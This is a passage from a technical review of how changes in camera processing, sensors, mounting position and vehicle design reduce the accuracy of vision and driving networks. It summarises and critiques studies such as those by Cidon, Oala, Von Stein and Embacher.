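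Noise removal barely improved accuracy (by 0.27 points on raw images and 0.09 on processed ones), perhaps because it also blurs fine detail. Tone mapping, which spreads out the dark values and compresses the bright ones, helped most. Together with black-level subtraction, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Without tone mapping, most pixel values are close to black and a few are very large. To test whether this uneven distribution itself reduces accuracy, Hansen and colleagues scaled the pixel values in CIFAR-10 between 0 and 1 and raised them to a power. This loses essentially no information, since taking the root restores the image. A ResNet-18 trained on the tenth powers was still 3.7 points less accurate than one trained on the original values.

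The researchers also tested a true mismatch by training a MobileNet on simulated images from one sensor and testing it on simulated images from another. With an image signal processor (ISP) tuned for each sensor, the network lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Without an ISP, its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%. This 22-point drop is about three times the average loss from training on raw images from the start, so unfamiliar data reduced accuracy more than unprocessed data did. A correctly tuned ISP protects against a sensor change by bringing both sensors' images close to the same standard, but some of that protection is lost if the tuning is wrong.

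### Why an average hides changed answers

A network's accuracy can stay almost constant while many of its individual answers change. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of this, called instability, in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They give a network several versions of the same picture and call the picture unstable if the network gives a correct answer for at least one version and a clearly wrong answer for at least one other. Instability is the percentage of pictures that are unstable. A picture that the network gets wrong in every version is not counted as unstable, even if the wrong answers differ.

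One experiment used two programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two different ISPs to convert raw photographs from two phones. A MobileNetV2 classifier correctly identified 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Adobe versions, and instability was 14.11%. If all three figures cover the same photographs, they can be used to calculate how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

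| | Right with Adobe | Wrong with Adobe |
|---|---|---|
| Right with ImageMagick | 45.30% | 9.45% |
| Wrong with ImageMagick | 4.66% | 40.59% |

The difference in accuracy is 9.45 − 4.66 = 4.79 points, because gains on some photographs cancel losses on others. Instability counts both groups, so it is 9.45 + 4.66 = 14.11%. Gains and losses also partly cancelled in the one-number detector described earlier.

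Saving the photographs as JPEG files at three quality settings produced accuracies of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs were unstable. A manufacturer that checked only the average accuracy after such a change would miss that the network now failed on some objects it used to recognise.

Cidon and colleagues also compared whole phones, using five models mounted in front of a screen in a darkened room to photograph the same pictures. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 64% across the phones, and overall instability was between 14% and 17%. The phones' processors and operating systems contributed little. When five phones ran the network on identical stored files, instability was 0.64%, and it fell to zero when the files did not need JPEG decoding.

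Most unstable pictures were borderline cases, in which the network had low confidence in both its right and wrong answers. In a smaller group, confidence was very high with one phone and low with another. A system that checked only its low-confidence answers would therefore catch many unstable pictures, but not all.

To reduce instability, Cidon and colleagues added a training penalty for responding differently to two versions of a picture. Ordinary further training on photographs from a Samsung phone left an instability of 7.22% between that phone and an iPhone. Pairing each Samsung photograph with its iPhone counterpart and adding the penalty reduced this to 3.91%. With only ten iPhone photographs per class, instability was 4.22%. Using random changes to hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and compression, with a different form of the penalty, gave 4.52% and required no iPhone photographs.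 The paper's headline reduction of 75% includes the effect of ordinary further training. Compared with that training alone, the best method reduced instability by 46%.

Using one converter for both phones' raw files helped much less, reducing instability by an average of 11.5% relative to the phones' own JPEG files. The phones still differed in their lenses and sensors, and possibly in the processing they apply before saving a "raw" file.

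### Corruptions that no camera produces

Many robustness tests add noise or blur to finished images. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) objects that the resulting images may not match the output of any real camera. Noise in a camera enters at the sensor, so it passes through the image signal processor (ISP), whereas noise added to a finished image does not. The ISP fills in missing colours, which spreads each noisy reading over neighbouring pixels, and its sharpening and smoothing alter the noise further.

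They state the objection formally. Let Φ be the processing that a camera applies to raw images. A test image is physically faithful to that camera if it equals Φ(x) for some possible raw image x. Adding noise ξ to a processed image v gives v + ξ, and there may be no camera and no raw image that could have produced it.

Oala and colleagues' alternative, drift synthesis, starts with stored raw files. An engineer reproduces another camera's processing in software, runs the files through it and tests the network on the output, without collecting new images with that camera. To demonstrate the method, they collected raw microscope images of white blood cells and raw drone images of cars. A ResNet-18 classified the cells, and a U-Net, a common segmentation network, marked the cars. They built twelve processing pipelines by combining three ways of filling in colours, two of sharpening and two of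 removing noise, while keeping the colour settings fixed. They trained a network on the output of each pipeline and tested it on all twelve.

For comparison, they applied effects from Common Corruptions, a standard set of alterations to finished images, at medium strength. They left out effects unrelated to an ISP, such as fog and snow.

| Test images | Accuracy on blood cells | IoU on cars |
|---|---|---|
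| Same pipeline as in training | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Changed pipelines, average | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted finished images, average | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Some individual pipelines had a larger effect than the averages suggest. One combination of steps severely reduced blood-cell accuracy, while most had little effect. For cars, a network trained with the simplest method of filling in colours scored 0.70 when tested with that method, and 0.67 and 0.66 with the other two.

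The corruptions caused about 13 times as much loss as the changed pipelines on blood cells and nearly four times as much on cars. These ratios are weak evidence for the objection, because they depend on the chosen strength of the corruptions and on pipelines that all share the same colour settings. Oala and colleagues accept that a like-for-like comparison is impossible. A stronger point is that the two tests ranked the networks differently. For blood cells, none of the three best training pipelines under changed processing was among the three best under corruption. For cars, one was. A developer who chose a network for its resistance to corruptions could therefore choose one that performs worse with a different ISP.

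The objection also applies to the main ImageNet experiments. Afifi and Brown altered finished images. Hansen and colleagues reconstructed raw data from finished images, but reconstruction cannot restore what the original cameras discarded. Both groups also tested their findings on real raw files. Afifi and Brown's test supports their finding, although accuracy fell less than in their main experiment. The test by Hansen and colleagues is less convincing because even their best network named only 15% of the objects correctly, although full processing again did better than none on average.

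### Searching for harmful settings

Drift synthesis tests processing settings that an engineer already has in mind. Drift forensics instead searches for the settings that harm a particular network most. Oala and colleagues wrote each processing step as a differentiable function, so that the network's error has a slope with respect to every setting. The search follows these slopes to minimise

λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y)

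Here V stands for the images under normal settings, Ṽ for the same images under changed settings, Y for the correct labels and L for the network's error on the changed images. Minimising the expression makes the error large while keeping the two sets of images similar. A larger value of the constant λ permits less change. The search adjusts one group of settings for the whole dataset, as a recalibration would, rather than the pixels of each image.

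Changing the black level or noise removal alone harmed the blood-cell network more than changing any other single setting. A recalibration may reset the black level. In one comparison, changes in blur altered the images almost twice as much as changes in black level, but the loss of accuracy was about a third smaller. Changes in sharpening altered the images without reducing accuracy. A small average difference between old and new pixel values therefore does not show that a recalibration is safe. The car-segmentation network was less sensitive overall.

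The search looks for the worst settings, so it doesn't show how likely those settings are. Oala and colleagues suggest that a developer could give customers a list of which settings they can change safely and which they should leave alone. The list would cover only the ISP, since the method does not model changes to the lens or the sensor's colour filters.

### Learned colour filters for driving

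All the networks in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, but two papers from 2026 examine colour response and image processing with more recent models. In *Beyond Bayer*, Khan and Gauch (2026) asked which colour filters work best for a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Most cameras use the Bayer pattern, a repeating square of one red, one blue and two green filters. Khan and Gauch simulated a sensor whose four filters could each pass any mixture of red, green and blue, and trained these mixtures together with SegFormer-B4, a segmentation network.

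Compared with fixed Bayer filters, the learned filters raised mean IoU by 0.017 (from 0.604 to 0.621) on KITTI-360, a set of street scenes in normal conditions, and by 0.023 on ACDC, which contains fog, night, rain and snow. The same network scored 0.640 on finished KITTI-360 colour images that had not passed through the simulated sensor, so learning the filters recovered about half of the accuracy lost in the simulation. The ACDC figure is less reliable because it compares runs with two versions of the sensor model. Khan and Gauch use such comparisons only to judge the direction of an effect.

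The learned filters ended up close to the Bayer pattern. Larger patterns, with nine or sixteen filters, scored lower on both datasets. The simulation started from ordinary three-colour images, so extra filters could only remix the same three colours while sampling each mixture less densely.

The network trained and ran with the same filters, so these gains do not measure the harm from a colour change. They suggest that the standard colour response gives a network most of the colour information it can use. If so, a network that fails after a modest recalibration probably fails because the colours are unfamiliar, and retraining on the new colours should help. Khan and Gauch did not test whether a network trained with its own filters copes worse with a replacement sensor.

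### Robot models under altered colours

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, tested how changing the image processing after training affects robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these policies build on large models pretrained on images and text, while others, known as world-action models, build on models trained to predict video. The researchers used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. They converted each rendered image into an approximate raw image, then changed one aspect of the processing at a time without retraining the policy.

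The colour experiments moved the white point, which is the colour a neutral grey object has in the image. The shift is measured as a distance on the u′v′ chart, a standard map of colours on which equal distances represent roughly equal visible differences. The experiments tested the policies with shifts of 0.06 and 0.075 in each of eight directions. The table gives the average success rates for three of the policies.

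| Policy | Normal colours | Shift of 0.06 | Shift of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-PI | 97.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| WM4A-Cosmos | 91.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-OFT | 97.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% |

Qwen3-PI was almost unaffected. The success rate of WM4A-Cosmos, a world-action model, depended on the direction of the colour shift, ranging from 90% down to 0.05% at a shift of 0.06. WM4A-Wan, another world-action model, succeeded 94% of the time with normal colours but no more than 22% of the time in five of the directions at 0.06. Liu and colleagues found that world-action models performed better with warmer colours than with cooler ones.

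The collapse of Qwen3-OFT is weak evidence about colour, because its success rate also fell to about 16 or 17% when the test halved or doubled the exposure or added the lowest level of noise. The policy was apparently sensitive to any departure from its usual images, or to something that all the altered images had in common. Qwen3-PI builds on the same family of pretrained models but produces its movements differently, so pretraining alone does not explain which policies are robust.

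Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness of Qwen3-PI and the related policies PI-0 and PI-0.5 to training on varied images. This agrees with the earlier results on augmentation, but the policies also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Training on varied images was not always enough. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, two policies trained with randomised lighting and textures still did better with some white points than with others.

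Exposure mattered more than colour in these tests, but some policies again tolerated large changes. Halving the exposure lowered the success rates of Qwen3-PI, PI-0 and PI-0.5 by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, but it reduced WM4A-Wan's success rate from 94% to 31%.

RawVLA is a small learned image signal processor (ISP) that adjusts exposure, colour and tone before the images reach an unchanged policy. On a real two-armed robot in low light, it raised the average success rate over four tasks from 0 to 66.5%. In normal light the rate was 75.0%, compared with 76.5% for the fixed ISP. Removing exposure control from the learned ISP lowered average success on LIBERO across five lighting levels by 11 points, while removing white balance lowered it by only 0.6. These tests concern difficult lighting rather than recalibration, but they show that better image processing can restore much of a policy's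 performance without retraining it.

Some modern pretrained models lose almost nothing under a colour shift. Qwen3-PI lost less than 1 point under strong shifts, whereas the older ImageNet classifiers lost 10 to 11 points on average. Other modern models lost far more than those classifiers. The figures are not directly comparable, because a robot takes new images as it moves and can correct an early mistake, while a classifier gets one attempt. Liu and colleagues did not test image classifiers or car detectors, so their results don't show how much of the loss remains in current driving systems.

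### The size of a routine change

The lower red gain in the earlier worked example of recalibration moves the white point by about 0.012 on the u′v′ chart, a fifth of the smaller shift that Liu and colleagues tested. Their larger shift, 0.075, is nearly as great as the difference between standard daylight and a tungsten bulb (0.081).

Afifi and Brown's images include changes as small as the one in the worked example. Moving the white balance from 6500 to 7500 kelvin shifts the white point by about 0.011. But their ImageNet results combine all ten versions of each image, so they don't isolate the effect of the small changes.

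A rough estimate can be made by assuming that 6500 kelvin is the correct setting and that the whole loss of accuracy comes from colour temperature. The five settings then lie an average of 0.031 from the correct white point, and the average loss is about 11 points. If the loss grows in proportion to the distance, a shift of 0.012 lowers accuracy by about 4 points. If it grows with the square of the distance, as the mean error of the one-number detector does for small offsets, the same shift lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. The published averages are not enough to determine which is correct. In either case, the share of changed answers could be larger than the loss in accuracy.

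None of the other experiments measures the effect of an ordinary recalibration of known size. Cidon and colleagues used two converters that differ in many settings at once, and the two sensors that Hansen and colleagues simulated do too. The twelve pipelines of Oala and colleagues do not change colour. The forensic search in the same study can make small changes, but it is designed to find the most harmful ones.

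Simulation also cannot recover information that the original camera never recorded. Two red paints may produce the same three colour values in one camera and different values in a camera with other filters. A program that starts from the first camera's values cannot tell the paints apart, so it cannot predict what the second camera would record. Tests that swap one camera for another include such differences. Photographs taken with a real camera at varied settings, like those in the ImageNet-ES dataset, include sensor effects that a simulation may get wrong.

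If a recalibration changes only the ISP, a developer could test its effect directly with just raw driving footage and the settings from before and after the workshop visit. They could process the same footage with both sets of settings, run the detector on each version and count the objects it finds in only one.

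## Experiments that replace or move the camera

Reprocessing stored footage can only use what the old camera recorded. A new camera changes the recording, and a new mounting position changes the view. *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (Von Stein, Wang and Elbaum, 2024) lists eight such changes at four companies that develop driving systems.

| Company | Before | After |
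|---|---|---|
| Woven Planet | Stereo depth accurate to 100 m | Accurate to 60 m |
| Waymo | Ordinary lens | Fisheye lens |
| Waymo | Shutter that reads the image row by row | Shutter that captures all rows at once |
| Argo | Surround cameras, 1920 × 1200 pixels | 2048 × 1550 pixels |
| Argo | Front stereo cameras, 2056 × 2464 pixels | 2048 × 1550 pixels |
| Argo | Landscape images | Portrait images |
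| Tesla | Black-and-white camera | Colour camera |
| Tesla | RCCC colour filter | RCCB colour filter |

The evidence behind the list is uneven. The Waymo and Argo entries cite public datasets, which document the cameras but not how a working system performed after the change. The Tesla entries cite TeslaDriver.net, an enthusiasts' website.

The filter names list the colours over each square of four light-sensitive cells, with R for red, B for blue and C for clear. An RCCC sensor has one red cell and three clear ones. Clear cells let in light of every colour, which helps at night, but the sensor records only total brightness and the red part of it. It can tell a red tail lamp from a white headlamp, but not a green sign from an equally bright blue one. An RCCB sensor has a blue cell in place of one clear cell, so software can estimate green by subtracting red and blue from the clear reading.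 To imitate the old RCCC sensor, software could replace each blue reading with an average of the neighbouring clear ones. Making an RCCC sensor imitate an RCCB one would be harder, because an RCCC sensor never records blue separately.

TeslaTap, a website for Tesla owners, also lists RCCC for the company's hardware version 2.0 and RCCB for version 2.5, but the news site Electrek lists RCCC for the later version 3. None of the three websites is an official Tesla source, so the change is plausible but its date is uncertain. Electrek also describes a larger change from version 3 to version 4, in which resolution rose from 1.2 to about 5 megapixels and the filter became an ordinary red, green and blue one.

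### Translating new images into old ones

Von Stein and colleagues propose PreFixer, which keeps the old driving network and translates the new camera's images for it. Engineers mount the old and new cameras side by side on one car and let the old network drive. At each moment they record an image from each camera and the steering angle, and nobody has to label the data.

The engineers then train a second network on the pairs. Its encoder compresses an image from the new camera into entries from a learned dictionary of visual patterns, and its decoder turns those entries into a picture like the old camera's. After training, the engineers can remove the old camera from the car, and the second network translates every new image before it reaches the driving network.

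Write x for the old camera's image, x̂ for the translation and s for the steering angle that the driving network computes from an image. Training minimises

|s(x̂) − s(x)| + ‖x̂ − x‖ + dictionary error

The middle term compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. On its own, it could give a good score to a translation that omitted a small but important detail, such as a faint lane marking that might cover 1% of the pixels. The steering term penalises the omission if it makes the driving network steer differently.

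Von Stein and colleagues tested PreFixer in BeamNG, a driving simulator, with a small network that steers from camera images. They chose ten difficult 100-metre stretches of road and ran every remedy 25 times on each. The car completed all ten with its original camera. They then simulated four new cameras: one with a fisheye lens, one with a shallower depth of field, one with higher resolution and one with lower resolution.

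| Remedy | Average distance driven, range over the four cameras |
|---|---|
| PreFixer, trained on 50,000 pairs | 87.2–93.0 m |
| Correction formula or program made for each change | 84.4–90.0 m |
| Fine-tuning the driving network on 50,000 new images | 71.8–82.5 m |
| Retraining on old images converted to look new | 37–64 m |

The study compares the remedies with one another rather than with an untreated camera, so PreFixer's gain over doing nothing is unclear. PreFixer outperforms the tailored corrections by about 3 metres. Its main advantage is that engineers don't need to devise a separate correction for each change.

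Retraining on converted images did worst for the higher-resolution camera, at 37 metres. The researchers had made the training images by enlarging small ones, which adds pixels but no detail, so the training images lacked the fine detail that the new camera recorded.

PreFixer also worked with less data. Cutting the training set from 50,000 pairs to 5,000 worsened its results by less than 5 metres for three of the cameras, but by 24 metres for the fisheye lens, which bends different parts of the image by different amounts.

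The roads were short, which makes these distances hard to interpret. An average of 90 metres could result from one run in ten failing at the start or from most runs failing near the end, and either would be a poor result on a real journey. The images were only 192 pixels wide, and the network controlled only steering. Von Stein and colleagues did not test a colour-filter change, a moved camera or two changes at once. The translator took about 7 milliseconds per image, five times as long as the steering network, although a compressed version took about 3.

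### A sensor swap with real photographs

*UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two real cameras. UniISP is a learned image signal processor (ISP) that its developers at the carmaker Li Auto train together with an object detector. They used 3,200 low-light outdoor photographs from a Sony camera and 4,000 from a Nikon, in which people had marked pedestrians, bicycles and cars.

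They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), the standard summary score for object detectors, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It reflects how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct across all operating thresholds, and is averaged over the classes.

| System | Training images | mAP on Nikon images |
|---|---|---|
| UniISP | Nikon | 38.4 |
| UniISP | Sony | 32.1 |
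| Detector on raw images, without UniISP | Nikon | 34.2 |

UniISP scores 6.3 points lower, a loss of 16%, when it trains on Sony images instead of Nikon images. Li and colleagues instead compare the Sony-trained system with the raw-image detector, and describe the gap of 2.1 points as a sign of reasonable transfer between sensors. Those two systems differ in image processing as well as training camera. UniISP scores 4.2 points higher than the raw-image detector when both train on Nikon images, and this advantage hides much of the harm from the unfamiliar sensor.

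Even the 6.3 points may not come entirely from the sensor. The Sony and Nikon collections contain different photographs and differ in size, so the Sony-trained system may also have learned from fewer or less suitable scenes. Li and colleagues did not report results for training on Nikon and testing on Sony, which would have helped separate these causes. The sensor probably matters more in low light than by day, because noise varies between sensors and is most visible in dark images.

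### Why a moved camera misplaces objects

A single image does not directly record distance. One clue to it is how far below the horizon an object touches the road. For a level camera at height h above a flat road, a point at distance Z appears

f × h / Z

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, the bottom of a car 30 metres away appears 50 pixels below the horizon. Software can reverse the formula: 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 metres.

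Suppose the same camera sits 0.65 metres higher on another vehicle, but the software still assumes a height of 1.5 metres. The car's lower edge appears 72 pixels below the horizon, so the software places the car at 21 metres. If the camera instead stays at 1.5 metres but tilts down by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 17 pixels. The car's lower edge is then only 33 pixels below where the software expects the horizon, so the software places the car at 46 metres.

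| True distance | Estimate, camera 0.65 m higher | Estimate, camera tilted down 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 m | 21 m | 46 m |
| 60 m | 42 m | 199 m |

The wrong camera height shortens every estimated distance by 30%. The error from the tilt grows quickly with distance, because distant objects appear so close to the horizon that a shift of a few pixels greatly changes the estimate.

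If the software uses this formula, entering the new height or angle corrects the estimate, and a car that re-estimates its camera angles while driving can update them itself. A neural network may instead have learned how image position relates to distance from training images all taken from one mounting height. That relation is then not stored as a number that someone can simply correct.

### Detection scores after a move

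Researchers usually study moved cameras in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because it can show the same traffic through different sets of cameras. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) used CARLA to test BEVDet, a detector that combines images from six cameras to map the objects around the car. Raising the cameras by 0.65 metres cut its mean average precision from 84.8 to 28.0. Changing their pitch by five degrees cut it from 81.1 to 49.1.

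The scoring rule explains part of the fall. Three-dimensional detectors of this kind get credit for an object only if they place its centre within a set distance, at most 4 metres, of the true centre. A car that the detector clearly detects but places 9 metres too close counts as both a miss and a false alarm. After the cameras moved up, the average position error rose from 0.21 to 1.36 metres even among objects that the scoring matched to a box.

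The paper attributes the errors to a change in the distance between the camera and the object, but that change seems too small to explain them. Raising a camera from 1.5 to 2.15 metres adds only 4 centimetres to its distance from a point on the road 30 metres ahead. The object's new position in the image is a more likely cause. The flat-road formula does not fully explain the errors, though, because it predicts more harm from a five-degree tilt than from the extra height. BEVDet presumably also used other cues, such as a car's apparent size.

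In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) gave one simulated vehicle two sets of six cameras, one placed as on a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and the other as on a very small car. The small-car cameras had the same lenses but sat closer together and 50 centimetres lower. The researchers trained six detectors on the SUV images and tested them on the small-car images.

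The proposed remedy converts the old training data to the new viewpoint. For each recorded scene, it trains a neural radiance field, a network that stores the scene in three dimensions and can render it from new positions. It checks the network by re-rendering the original views, then renders what the small car's cameras would have seen. The labels carry over because the objects have not moved, so the detector can then train on the rendered images.

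| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on rendered small-car images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

All scores are mAP on real simulator images from the small car's cameras. Moving from the SUV to the small car lowered the score by an average of 18.5 points, and rendering reduced the loss to 7.8. Training on small-car images and testing on SUV images caused a similar loss, so the drop came mainly from the mismatch between training and test viewpoints. The lower viewpoint itself reduced scores by about 3.5 points, because nearby cars hide more of the road from a low camera.

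The detector's design mattered a great deal. BEVFormer starts from a fixed grid of places on the ground. It uses the cameras' stored positions to find the pixels that show each place, then collects information from those pixels. Moving a camera changes which pixels BEVFormer uses but does not change the grid. PETR attaches position codes to the image features and learns how to use them. Embacher and colleagues think it learns the codes of one camera arrangement too closely, but they did not test this explanation separately.

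BEVDet gained almost nothing from the rendered images, apparently because it was sensitive to flaws in the rendering, which cancelled the benefit of the correct viewpoint. In another experiment, each detector was trained on rendered images from the original SUV viewpoint and tested on ordinary images from the same viewpoint. BEVDet lost 19.6 points, while the others lost between 4 and 6.

### Predicting the loss from camera positions

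*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built in CARLA, meant to help a carmaker with many models predict which camera arrangements, or rigs, can share a detector. The benchmark shows 115 scenes through 14 rigs, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. Five of the rigs each change one property of a basic SUV rig. One changes the cameras' direction, one their position and one their field of view, while the other two add or remove cameras.

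The researchers trained four detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. Widening the field of view from 65 to 90 degrees made three of the detectors fail almost completely. However, accuracy was already low when the training and test rigs matched, with the best detector averaging only 16 mAP.

Their main metric, Rig Contrastive Distance, needs only the cameras' specifications. For camera i on one rig and camera j on another, it computes

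cost = λₜ × distance + λᵣ × angle between directions + λ_f × difference in field of view

It then pairs the cameras to minimize the total cost and averages the cost over the pairs. The final distance is a weighted combination of this average and a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras. Bader and colleagues chose the weights to fit the losses on the basic SUV rig and its variants, then tested the metric on the other rigs.

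For three detectors, the metric ranked the unseen combinations of rigs fairly well. Its rank correlation with the measured losses was between 0.72 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For the fourth, Fast-BEV, the correlation was only 0.10, but fitting the weights to all four detectors together raised it to 0.59. The metric predicts the size of a loss less reliably than its rank.

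Bader and colleagues conclude from the weights that camera position matters most. For BEVDet, the weight is 2.4 for position and 0.2 for field of view, but position is in metres and field of view appears to be in degrees. If so, moving every camera by half a metre would add 1.2 to the cost, while widening every lens by 25 degrees would add 5.7. The researchers' test of removing one term at a time also suggests that field of view matters more for BEVDet. Removing field of view lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.33, while removing position raised it slightly. Position did matter most for PETR, whose correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.22 without it.

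A second metric, Rig Variance, averages the differences between the cameras within one rig. Detectors tended to score lower on rigs with more varied cameras, but training on such rigs helped two of the detectors perform better on unfamiliar rigs.

Bader and colleagues also trained one detector on a mixture of six rigs, using the same total amount of data as for a single rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38%, 48% and 71% lower than detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture improved average transfer to new rigs, but the best single training rigs still did better. The experiment does not measure how much a manufacturer would gain by adding data for each rig instead of dividing a fixed amount among them.

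All these moves are large, representing differences between vehicle models rather than the small misalignment that a workshop corrects after replacing a windscreen. The projection example suggests that even one degree can matter for distant objects, but none of the experiments measures how such a small change affects detection scores.

### Moving a LiDAR

The sensor-placement track of the 2025 RoboSense competition used LiDAR rather than cameras. Teams had to build a detector for simulated LiDAR data from CARLA that would work with unfamiliar sensor positions without retraining for each one. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives scores of 60.5 mAP for the organisers' baseline and 78.4 for the winning entry. Kong, Xie and colleagues call this an 18% relative improvement, but the gain is 17.9 points, or about 30% of the baseline's score.

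A detector can learn where objects usually lie in the sensor's coordinates, but these locations change when the sensor moves. To keep its detector from relying on them, the winning team described each small cluster of points by its average position and spread, which directed the detector towards the shapes of objects. Beyond 30 metres, where points are sparse, the team used an ordinary detector.

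Several teams mixed sensor placements in their training data. One team first merged successive LiDAR sweeps into a denser picture, which raised its score from 60.5 to 72.9. Mixing placements then raised the score to 74.3, so most of the gain came from denser data. Another team combined both steps with averaging over altered copies of each test scene. Its score on varied placements rose from 63.0 to 74.6, still below the 90.4 it scored when the placement was fixed.

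### The data each remedy needs

The remedies differ most in what they require from the new camera.

| Remedy | Data from the new camera | Other requirements | Remaining loss | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating images back (PreFixer) | 50,000 unlabelled images, paired with old ones | Both cameras on one car | 7–13 m of 100 m | Simulation |
| Rendering old scenes from the new position | None | Old scenes with labelled 3D boxes; retraining | 7.8 mAP on average | Simulation |
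| Fine-tuning | Labelled images, about 280 moments in one test | A trained detector | 10.6 mAP | Real recordings |
| Training on many rigs | None | Labelled data from the other rigs | 38–71% of mAP | Simulation |

The remaining losses are not comparable because the tasks and the sizes of the changes differ, but the methods' requirements are easier to compare. PreFixer needs no labels, but the old camera must still be available. It suits replacing a camera in the same position better than moving it, since a moved camera may not see everything the old one saw. Rendering can begin before the new vehicle exists, but learning each scene takes about an hour and a half of computing, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes that Embacher and colleagues used.

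*Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* tested a car detector across two collections of real driving data, Lyft and nuScenes. Trained on Lyft alone, the detector scored 10.2 mAP on nuScenes, compared with 47.5 for a detector trained on all of nuScenes from the start. Fine-tuning the Lyft detector on 1% of the nuScenes training data, a few hundred labelled moments, raised its score to 36.9 and closed over 70% of the gap. Fine-tuning on 5% raised it to 43.4. The two collections differ in their cities and traffic as well as their cameras, so the camera change accounts for only part of what the detector had to relearn.

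The paper's own method did better with the same labels. It first trains the detector to give consistent depths wherever neighbouring cameras see the same area, which raised the score on nuScenes to 28.1 without any nuScenes data. It then adds small trainable modules beside the existing layers and fine-tunes only those, which raised the score to 40.4 mAP with 1% of the labels. Because the original layers stay unchanged, a manufacturer could use one base network for both cameras and add the modules only in cars with the new one.

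## Studies of changing and differing vehicle designs

Researchers can't control which car designs are on the road, so they study design change by comparing existing images of cars, grouped by production year, date of the photograph or country. Every such grouping also changes things other than the designs, so a fall in accuracy between groups does not by itself show that the designs caused it. Sensor changes are easier to isolate, because researchers can process one photograph in two ways or film one simulated street with two sets of cameras.

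### Cars of four decades

In *Does Evolution cause a Domain Shift?*, Rematas, Fernando and colleagues (2013) presented design change as a previously unstudied cause of distribution shift. They used Google's image search to collect 1,088 images of six car models: the Mercedes E Class and S Class, the BMW 3 Series and 7 Series, and the Volkswagen Golf and Passat. Each model kept its name between 1972 and 2013 while its body changed, giving 35 generations in all.

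Rematas and colleagues trained a classifier on 369 images of cars built in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, then tested it on 358 other images from the same decades and 361 images of later cars. The classifier separated the classes by counting how often each of 128 kinds of small image patch occurred, and did not use a neural network. It was less accurate on the later cars, both at naming the model and at naming the maker. The paper shows the drop only in a bar chart, without figures. The chart's scale stops at 40% for models and 50% for makers, so the classifier was weak even on cars from its own period.

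A classifier could also tell the older images from the later ones with an accuracy of about 70%. The usual formula turns this into a proxy for the divergence between the two sets:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate) = 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The distance can be at most 2. Because the bound of Ben-David and colleagues includes half the divergence, a distance of 0.8 allows 40 percentage points of extra error, even before the term λ. A classifier that was perfect on the older cars could still be wrong about 40% of the later ones without breaking the bound. The actual classifier was wrong about the maker of at least half the older cars, so its guarantee is an error rate of 90% or worse. Guessing among three equally common makers gives 67%. (Strictly, the bound applies to tasks with two classes, so this is only an illustration.)

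The 70% accuracy may also overstate the difference between the periods. The collection contains 727 older images and 361 later ones, so always answering "older" would be right 67% of the time. If the test used equal numbers from each period, 70% is well above chance and the distance of 0.8 is reasonable. If it used the whole collection, the classifier was barely better than always answering "older". Rematas and colleagues do not say which they used.

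The images were sorted by when the car was built, with no record of when each photograph was taken. A picture of a 1975 Golf could be a scan of an old print or a digital photograph from a recent classic-car show. Images of older cars may therefore differ from those of newer cars in film, background and setting as well as in design.

### Choosing a model by production year

If designs change gradually, a car's production year might help to choose a suitable network for it. Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2019), in *AdaGraph*, tested this idea. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its average and spread. AdaGraph divides the training images into groups by production year and viewpoint and stores a separate set of rescaling numbers θ for each group. For a group without training images, it takes a weighted average over the groups k that it knows:

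θ(new) = Σ w(k) θ(k) / Σ w(k)

The weight w(k) shrinks exponentially as the year and viewpoint of group k become less like those of the new group. The other layers stay the same for every group.

The main test was to distinguish four body types in 24,151 photographs of cars built between 2009 and 2014. The photographs formed 30 groups, one for each combination of six build years and five viewpoints. In each experiment, one group supplied labelled images, another served as the test set, and the remaining 28 supplied unlabelled images. Pairing each labelled group with every other group as the test set gave 30 × 29 = 870 experiments.

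| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on the labelled group only | 54.0% |
| The same, with a normalisation layer | 56.1% |
| AdaGraph, given the year and viewpoint | 60.1% |
| AdaGraph, inferring the group from the image | 60.8% |
| Training that also uses unlabelled images from the test group | 60.9% |

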